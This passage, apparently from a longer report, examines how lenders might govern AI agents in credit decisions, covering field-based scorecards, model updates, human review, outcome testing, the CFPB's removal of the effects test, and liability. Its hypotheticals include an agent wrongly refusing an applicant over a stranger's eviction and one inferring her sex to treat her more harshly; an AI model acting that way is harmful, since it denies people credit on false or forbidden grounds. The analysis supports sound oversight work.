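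This guarantee is weaker when a language model fills in the fields. In a separately trained model, the part that reads X-rays is trained without the final grades, but a language model has already learned a lot about who repays loans. If it can infer that the form is for a loan, it may resolve doubtful cases based on its overall assessment of the applicant, which is how a yes/no field could produce the score of 0.09 above. The lender can reduce this risk by giving each field to a separate model that receives only the relevant documents and no information about what the answer is for. Khoo and colleagues similarly recommend a dedicated language model that extracts only the required fields and discards the other text, though mainly as a defence against hidden instructions.

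Information can also bypass the fields. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero for leakage because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A lender would create the same bypass by adding a box for the agent's comments, or by showing the agent's notes to a loan officer who can overrule the scorecard. So the lender needs to check that the fields contain only what they should and that nothing else affects the result.

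### Versions built on language models

Recent versions use language models to define or fill in the concepts. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, Barlier and Skrlj (2026) had a cheap language model sort texts into a few named categories. It labelled book reviews, for example, as very detailed, moderate, superficial or barely substantive, and could label 80,000 texts in about half an hour. An ordinary statistical model then used the labels to make predictions, such as whether readers would find a review helpful. The labels improved predictions on all three datasets, and adding two less readable representations of the text improved them further. The named categories therefore missed some useful information, even though a language model had chosen them to predict well.

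*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with a written description of each image, and a second model classifies the image from the description alone. The paper describes this as leakage-free by construction, since the classifier never sees the image. A lender could similarly decide from only the agent's written summary. Nothing outside the summary would then affect the decision, but the summary could mention the applicant's church, her late husband or anything else, so it would be a poor substitute for approved fields.

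Language models also make mistakes when they fill in concepts. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for ignoring errors from hallucination, and proposes measuring each label's uncertainty and allowing for it in training. A lender could more simply let the agent answer "unknown", which would send the field to an employee. This is safer than letting the agent enter a probability, because a probability can leak more information.

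None of these studies tested credit decisions, but *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review, includes a system that combines financial data with personality traits extracted by a language model. A personality field would meet the two-stage design's formal requirements if somebody approved it. But an applicant could hardly prove that she is more conscientious than the form records, so people who approve fields should also ask what evidence could show that an entry is wrong.

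With well-defined fields, the two-stage design restores most of the benefits of a permitted list. For *true reasons*, the lender again has points on a common scale and can use the CFPB's methods to choose the principal reasons. A reviewer can test any reason with one calculation, whereas replaying the agent took 20 runs. *Correction of errors* works well if the agent attaches the passage that supports each entry and the lender shows it to the applicant. *Review before use* covers the scorecard and the definitions, but not the evidence about a particular person. *Exclusion of forbidden grounds* works about as well as with any short list if the lender checks for leakage. Each definition has *a responsible person* who approved it. However, the lender can't use any fact that doesn't fit a field, so it loses some accuracy, as it would with any short list.

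### Keeping the fixed model fixed

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* describes how a supplier's update could change the way an agent extracts income from documents, so that the same applicant gets a different decision even though the scorecard hasn't changed. In one of its experiments, successive releases of a commercial model judged 32 invented financial cases over about six months. The later releases changed the usual decision in about 9% of the cases, always to a more cautious one.

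Updating the deciding model causes a similar problem. The same paper describes a simple credit model trained on about 5,800 records and then retrained on about 7,700, with the same five inputs and thresholds. The two versions were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.7901 and 0.7899, but they gave different decisions for 23 of 1,937 applicants. One applicant's predicted risk fell from 55.8% to 54.9%, which changed a refusal to a referral for further review.

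The paper recommends that a financial institution give an agent only as much authority as its records can later justify. It distinguishes agents that assist, recommend, act with approval and act alone. The institution should renew its approval whenever the underlying model, the arrangement of agents or the available controls change, not only on a fixed schedule. It should keep the model and records needed for a replay. If a supplier won't allow that, the institution should run a model on its own computers or delegate less. One way to delegate less is to let an agent fill in fields while a saved scorecard decides.

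The experiments support part of this advice. They show that updates can change individual decisions without affecting overall accuracy, and that a saved copy of the old credit model reproduced the original refusal exactly. They don't test whether institutions that renew approvals after each change catch more mistakes or treat applicants better. The paper leaves the testing of its predictions about how organisations behave to later research.

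### Letting the agent propose new inputs

A fixed form would eventually miss things that a capable agent could discover. The lender could let the agent read widely and suggest new fields, but no new field would affect an applicant until people had defined, tested and approved it. For example, after reading thousands of applications, the agent might suggest "rent paid on time in each of the last twelve months".

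Feng and colleagues provide the closest evidence that this could work. Their method starts with a few yes/no questions about a text. It drops one question, shows a language model a summary of half the data, and asks it to propose replacements. The language model then answers the new questions for every record, and the method uses the other half of the data to decide whether to accept one of them. A bad suggestion can therefore fail on data that the language model didn't use to propose it.

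This approach was tested at a hospital that wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. The hospital's existing model used laboratory results and similar data, and had an AUC of 0.60. Adding four questions about doctors' notes raised the AUC to 0.64, although with only 500 test patients the plausible range (0.58 to 0.70) includes the old figure. Four clinicians rated the relevance of each method's inputs on a scale from 1 to 3. The questions about doctors' notes averaged 2.5, and the inputs from the other methods, including the hospital's own model, scored 2.1 or less.

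The clinicians gave their ratings after the method had chosen its questions, so the study didn't test human approval. Approval also requires more than judging relevance. One of the study's questions was about substance dependence, which makes sense in a hospital, but a European lender would have to reject it as health data even if it predicted default well.

Barlier and Skrlj's system is faster and has no human approval. In each round, a language model receives pairs of cases that the current model has ranked in the wrong order and proposes about 90 new categories to separate them. The system used at most ten of the resulting inputs. In lending, this kind of search could be very good at finding proxies for forbidden traits. If such a trait helps predict default but isn't available to the current model, it may be what separates the pairs, and the language model will search the text for something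 that reveals it. The people approving the inputs would have to test for this, for example with the input accountability test, and check both single fields and combinations.

They would also need help with the volume. Fifteen rounds of 90 suggestions make 1,350. If each review took a hypothetical two hours, one employee would need well over a year to review them all, but only 20 hours to review the best ten. So software has to reject most suggestions, and people approve from a shortlist. The shortlist may contain near-duplicates. In another of Feng and colleagues' tests, the method found several versions of a question about smoking that couldn't be distinguished using the data. A lender would have to choose between such versions on other grounds, like which one an applicant could most easily check.

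Approving a new field can take much longer than the review itself. If the scorecard predicts whether borrowers fall behind within two years, a validator needs the new field's value for people who borrowed at least two years ago. The lender may be able to work out past rent payments from old bank statements, if it kept them. If the field depends on web pages that an agent read for only some applicants, the lender may have to start collecting the data now and wait two years for results.

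| | Source limits | Fixed fields | Proposed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a new kind of fact can count | At once, if an approved source contains it | Not until someone redesigns the form | After definition, testing and approval |
| Whom it can help | Anyone for whom the agent happens to find and use it | Nobody outside the existing fields | Every later applicant who has it |
| What people see before it counts | The source | The definition | The definition, and evidence that it predicts repayment |

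Once people have approved an input, the five tests work as they do for any other field. *Review before use* may work better than it does with the usual scorecard, because the lender keeps a record of the alternatives it rejected and why. The design also recovers some of the accuracy lost by using a fixed form, but only after a delay and only for facts that many people share.

The strongest fact in our applicant's favor is that her employer recently changed hands and kept its staff, but this is too rare to validate as a field. Suppose it is true of 1 in 2,000 applicants. A lender with 100,000 applicants a year would see 50 of them. Even if it lent to all 50 and four defaulted (8%), it could only estimate their true default rate as between about 2% and 19%. No validator could approve a field on that evidence, and another year or two of data wouldn't help much. The new owner may still be a good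 reason to lend to her, but somebody would have to judge that in her individual case.

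## Human review, testing of outcomes and liability

A loan officer is the obvious person to judge whether the bakery's new owner is a good reason to lend. This kind of human review is one of three safeguards that don't depend on knowing a system's inputs in advance. The others are testing the pattern of a lender's decisions and making somebody pay for the harm those decisions cause. If these safeguards made up for letting an agent choose its own evidence, the fifth premise of the case for specified inputs would be false.

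### European rules on human review

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

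A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA went further and argued that it made no decisions at all. A lender had refused an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When OQ asked how the score worked, SCHUFA explained it only in outline, claiming that the details were a trade secret and that the lender alone had made the decision. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The judges were concerned that SCHUFA would otherwise owe OQ no explanation, and that the lender couldn't provide one because it didn't know how the score worked.

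By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply when a loan officer signs off on an agent's recommendation. If she overrules the agent in only 3 of 1,000 cases, a court could well find that she draws strongly on its recommendations. But the judgment sets no threshold, and a low override rate could also mean that the agent is usually right.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Those people should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. These duties don't apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that EU legislators have delayed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies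 to systems used for credit and hiring.

They also find that Article 14 leaves much of the work of oversight unassigned. The provider must design for oversight and tell the deployer (here, the lender) which measures to take, but they see no clear duty on the deployer to carry out those measures. The deployer does have to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to competent people with suitable training and authority. A lender could largely meet those duties by appointing one well-trained employee who has no time for oversight. The gap matters less if the lender builds its own agent, because it is then also the provider.

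Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the usual controls suit agents. A stop button requires someone to anticipate what should trigger it, and undoing an action requires a safe state to return to. A refused loan is easier to undo than many things an agent might do, since the lender can reopen the application, but by then our applicant may have lost her job because she had no car.

### How well people check a machine's advice

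Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the best-known review of the evidence, compares 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms. Green concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes flawed software look acceptable, so governments adopt systems they should have rejected. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

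*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a newer experiment on hiring, supports his first point. In it, 528 people screened CVs with help from simulated AI systems. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or the advice showed no racial preference, but when it favoured one race, they favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. Recruiters who will work with the person they choose may check more carefully, but they also have more CVs to read.

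The problem may not be specific to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. If that holds for lending, replacing the agent with a junior analyst who writes recommendations wouldn't make the loan officer more sceptical.

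Deference can also change over time. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back. A lender that measures its reviewers' behaviour only in the first month could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much they will defer later.

Even when reviewers engage with the advice, they may not improve the average decision. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. This is a weaker objection to review in lending than it seems, because review isn't only meant to improve average accuracy. A loan officer who is worse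 than the AI agent at predicting default could still notice that an eviction in an applicant's file belongs to somebody else.

### What 2.4 minutes a case allows

Her workload partly determines whether she notices. Suppose five reviewers, each working eight hours, have to approve a total of 1,000 of the agent's recommendations. That leaves 2.4 minutes a case. The applicant's file contains 14 documents, so a reviewer has about ten seconds for each. That is enough time to see the word "eviction" but probably not to compare middle initials.

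Spending 20 minutes on every case would take 42 reviewers. The lender could instead have its five reviewers look only at refusals. If the agent recommends refusing 300 of the 1,000 applicants, the reviewers would have 8 minutes for each refusal. Alternatively, they could pick 60 refusals at random and spend 40 minutes on each, which is long enough to trace a claim to its source, but the other 240 people would get no review.

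These are versions of the arrangements that Darapaneni and colleagues compare. In the version with 1,000 cases, they would look roughly like this:

| Oversight model | What people do | In the lender's case | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve each decision | 2.4 minutes a case | Reviewers approve by reflex |
| On the loop | Monitor, and step in on exceptions | They read the cases that software flags | Attention fades, or there are too many alerts |
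| Over the loop | Set objectives and review overall results | They read a monthly report | They discover harm to individuals late |
| Layered | Combine the others according to the stakes | They approve refusals and monitor the rest | Nobody is sure who should take over a hard case |

All four models were built for systems that give a person a prediction. Darapaneni and colleagues add that nobody can approve every action an agent takes in a long task, and that an unusual action isn't necessarily harmful. A harmful action can also look ordinary. Software that flags exceptions would probably let our applicant's case through, because a refusal that follows a court listing with the applicant's name on it doesn't look unusual.

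They recommend that reviewers form their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and that they give reasons whether they agree or disagree. The first measure probably helps the most, but it also gives up most of the time the lender hoped to save. They also want training to include cases known to be wrong, and a lender could test its reviewers the same way. If it adds 50 files containing a stranger's eviction to the queue and the reviewers approve 40 of the refusals, the review catches about a fifth of such mistakes. The lender can't learn this from how often reviewers overrule the agent, because a rate of 2% could mean either careless reviewers or an excellent agent.

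Human review also complicates the *true reasons* test. If the loan officer disregards the eviction but refuses the applicant because of her debts, the notice should give the debts as the reason, even if the agent gave a different one. If the officer only glanced at the recommendation before approving it, the reasons are still the agent's, and a notice that presents them as the officer's own judgement is misleading.

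### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, even though the system had left the operator with little control. This protects the technology, and often the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over. Much of the later discussion was about their mistakes.

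A loan officer who has 2.4 minutes for each case is in much the same position. If the applicant complains, the lender can produce a record that a named employee approved the refusal. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that this approval doesn't move responsibility away from the lender, and that a long series of reflexive approvals is evidence of a badly designed review. They accept that no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that uses an agent and the employee who reviews it.

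They also borrow two conditions for meaningful human control from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who wrote about autonomous weapons. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A lender that names the loan officer as a responsible person meets the second condition only if she had the time, information and authority to reach a different decision. If she didn't, whoever set her workload is a better candidate.

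### Testing the pattern of decisions

Outcome testing doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. Gillis simulated a mortgage lender and showed how poorly a list of inputs controls a model. She then proposed that regulators examine the model's outcomes for a test population. The regulator applies the lender's pricing rule to a dataset of people whose race, sex and finances it knows, and compares the results. It can do this before the lender uses the rule on anyone.

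She has the regulator ask whether the rule treats people alike if they are similar in the ways that may legitimately affect a loan, and whether it widens or narrows the gap between groups compared with some baseline, such as the lender's older method. The second comparison is useful because traditional lending has always had gaps, and a regulator who demanded perfectly equal results might block a model that improved on it.

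Suppose the test population includes 400 people with similar incomes, debts and payment histories, and half of them have a forbidden trait. The model refuses 60 of the 200 with the trait and 30 of the 200 without it, so the refusal rates are 30% and 15%. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator can establish this without examining the model's internals. The same test would also detect the model that combined a store card with renting.

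The acceptable size of a gap is a separate choice. As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators have long treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Here the approval rates are 70% and 85%, a ratio of 0.82, so the model would pass even though the gap is clearly real.

The regulator also has to decide who counts as similar. In the store-card example, people with the trait did default three times as often as the others. If the regulator matches people on their risk of default, the model treats similar people alike, but if it matches them on income and debt, the model refuses everyone with the trait and nobody else. Testing outcomes therefore moves the argument about which considerations are legitimate from the choice of inputs to the choice of whom to compare.

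Agents are also harder to test because Gillis had in mind a rule that a regulator could run on stored data. Invented applicants have no court records or news stories for an agent to find. The regulator could give the agent saved evidence sets and change only the names, which would test how it weighs evidence but not how it searches. To test the search, the regulator would have to study decisions about real applicants, and by then the lender will have refused some of them.

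None of this explains why our applicant was refused. If she has the trait and is among the 60 people refused, the regulator can tell her that the model refuses people like her twice as often as similar people without the trait. At the other group's rate it would have refused 30 of them, but nobody can say whether she is one of the extra 30. The test may also miss what happened to her. If credit files mix up strangers equally often in both groups, those mistakes add about the same number of refusals to each, so the test would not detect them. Outcome testing is a good way to check the *exclusion of forbidden grounds*, but it does almost nothing for *correction of errors*.

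### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Whether a lender must act on a gap depends on which kind of discrimination the law covers. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a forbidden ground, such as taking points off an applicant's score because she is a woman. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, even if no one intends to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case about a power company that required a high school diploma and certain test scores for jobs that didn't need them.

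A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. The applicant identifies a practice that causes the gap in outcomes, and the lender then tries to show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need. For a credit model, that alternative might be another model that predicts default about as well and refuses fewer people with the protected trait.

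Regulation B had recognised this kind of claim since 1977, under the name "effects test". The CFPB removed the test effective July 21, 2026, as part of what NCLC describes as a government-wide effort under an April 2025 executive order. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues mainly from the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the effects of an action. Employment law, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act covers making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids discriminating "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics.

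The older rule relied on congressional committee reports, including a Senate report that left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB gives these reports little weight because it considers the Act's text clear. It also has practical worries that lenders trying to avoid gaps between groups might design their policies with race in mind, which the Act is supposed to prevent, and that they might avoid cheaper or more innovative methods because they can't predict the effects on each group.

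The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Opponents pointed out that *Griggs* used the phrase "on the basis of", that Congress declined to pass bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit the Act to intentional discrimination, and that a federal appeals court has held that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. Their hardest point for the CFPB to answer concerns another part of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this part allows disparate-impact claims, although its wording doesn't mention effects. The CFPB replies that the Court explained this only briefly, and that nothing near the ban in the credit Act refers to effects either. This distinction is reasonable, but it relies on a lot of interpretation for an argument that supposedly rests on plain text.

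The new rule still covers a neutral criterion that works as a proxy if someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected trait. It applies to a lender who picks zip codes to avoid Black borrowers. It is a poor fit for a model that reconstructs a trait from permitted inputs because the trait improves its predictions, since this can happen without anyone at the lender wanting it or knowing about it.

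Outcome tests may still have some legal use. Gillis argues that regulators need them for disparate treatment as well. In comments on the new rule, one industry group accepted that some elements of a disparate-impact claim could serve as evidence of disparate treatment. But a statistical gap would be only one step towards proving intent, and lenders have less reason to look for gaps that the rule doesn't forbid. Two consultancies that test credit models for bias, which have an interest in the matter but are also among the few in a position to know, say in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that they have already lost work.

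### The lawsuits, and the law that remains

The alliance and three other organisations, including the two consultancies, sued the CFPB on May 27, 2026, in the federal court in Washington. They argue that the rule contradicts the statute and that the agency didn't justify it properly. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) points out that they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so lenders have been subject to it since July. Both sides want a ruling without a trial, and their written arguments are due to finish on January 12, 2027. The same publication expects an appeal whoever wins, and thinks the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

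The plaintiffs must first show that they have a right to sue. An organisation must prove that the rule directly interfered with its core activities, which is a common obstacle (Mayer Brown, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

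Other laws still cover some disparate impact. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't amend the Fair Housing Act, so a refused mortgage applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim. That doesn't help someone who wants a car loan, but state law may, depending on where she lives. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules. One commenter on the federal rule expected such laws to lead banks to keep their compliance programmes largely unchanged.

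Congress left the Federal Reserve in charge of the credit discrimination rules for many car dealers, so the CFPB's change doesn't apply to them. If our applicant had borrowed from one of these dealers instead of a bank or finance company, the loan would have been covered by the Federal Reserve's regulation.

She could also ask a court to read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for itself, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. But the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that stopped testing for gaps in July 2026 might therefore avoid liability for that period even if the CFPB eventually loses.

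### The responsibility gap

The third safeguard is to hold somebody responsible for the harm. Matthias (2004) argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that learning machines make this harder. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know how it works and can control it. We can blame a manufacturer for selling a faulty drill, for example, because it had the chance to find the fault. But if a machine keeps learning after it leaves its makers, neither they nor its user can predict what it will do, and Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for it. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

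An agent fits this description fairly well, even if its underlying model never changes, because nobody at the lender knew that it would search for an eviction. The usual reply is that the lender knew it couldn't predict the system's searches, but still chose to use it for decisions about people's loans and profited from it. The lender could have limited the system's authority or used a scorecard instead. An employer is often liable for what its employees do at work, even though it can't predict or control all of it.

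This reply settles most of the legal problem and some of the moral one. A court can order the lender to pay without deciding whether anyone there deserves blame. Matthias could accept that and still say that no individual was at fault when the agent confused two women with the same name.

The responsibility gap remains wherever the law requires a guilty state of mind. Under the effects test, an unjustified disparity was enough, whatever an agent intended. Under the new version of Regulation B, the applicant has to show an intention to disadvantage people because of a protected trait. If an agent infers from an applicant's name that she is probably a woman and treats her more harshly, it is unclear whether the agent's notes count as the lender's intention, and there may be no employee who intended to disadvantage her. To that extent, the CFPB has created a responsibility gap that didn't exist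 before July.

### Suing the company that made the software

Applicants can sue software vendors as well as lenders. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform of the software company Workday and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, arguing that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers made the decisions.

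In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead but dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. She reasoned that if employers had handed the job of rejecting candidates to Workday, as Mobley alleged, the company was acting on their behalf and discrimination law could apply to it directly. She distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort candidates by its own criteria. She also thought that treating software differently from a human who did the same job would leave a large gap in the law. The CFPB's rule would now be an obstacle to a refused borrower who brought a disparate-impact claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

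In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its tools were involved in rejecting 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The rulings matter for accountability because a vendor's records cover all of its customers, whereas one applicant can hardly detect a pattern and one employer sees only its own candidates.

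*SCHUFA* has a similar effect in European data protection law, since it puts duties on the company that calculates a score as well as on the lender that uses it. In US credit law, Regulation B counts anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions as a creditor. A vendor whose agent refuses most of a lender's applicants might fall under that definition, though, like Workday, it would no doubt argue that it only supplies a tool.

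Making vendors liable as well as lenders reduces the problem of many hands, because each has a reason to demand information from the other. Extending liability to vendors may still not be enough. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the company that builds a system often lacks information about the underlying model, which a third company made. They also note that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, so a person harmed in Europe has to complain to an authority or rely on other laws.

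### Compensation without true reasons

Suppose a lender's agent wrongly refuses 500 people a year, costing each an average of $2,000, and the lender could prevent this by spending $400,000 on better checks. The harm is $1 million, so the checks are worthwhile. If every victim won compensation, the lender would buy the checks. But people who don't know why they were refused seldom know they have a claim. If only one in ten sues and wins, the lender pays $100,000 and saves money by leaving the agent as it is. These figures are invented, but they show why liability can't simply replace giving reasons, because it partly depends on them.

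Higher damages could make up for the missing claims. In this example, the lender would have to pay each successful claimant more than $8,000 before the checks became cheaper. But in a class action, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act caps punitive damages at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. For a large bank, that is little compared with the cost of redesigning a lending system.

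A legislature could also require lenders to compensate everyone they wrongly refuse, without proof of fault. Many countries compensate injured workers in roughly this way, and it often gets money to people faster than a lawsuit would. But it isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, because the lender never has to explain or justify anything, and nobody judges its conduct. Our applicant would have $2,000, but her credit file would still contain a stranger's missed payment, so the next lender would probably refuse her too.

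A lawsuit can do better, as *Millstone* showed, because a court can make the lender hand over its records and its employees answer questions. But the explanation may come years late, and most cases settle before a court establishes anything in public. In a settlement, the company often pays without admitting wrongdoing or explaining its decision to the applicant.

If a lender couldn't show why its AI agent refused an applicant, courts could presume that the refusal was unjustified and require the lender to prove otherwise. The European Commission proposed a milder version in 2022. Under its draft directive on AI liability, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and presumed that the company had breached its duty of care if the company didn't comply. The Commission dropped the proposal in 2025. A presumption against lenders would give them a financial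 reason to save what their agents read and to test the reasons those agents give, even if no regulator required it. It would work best for applicants who can afford to sue, and lawyers would rarely take a case over an $18,000 car loan.
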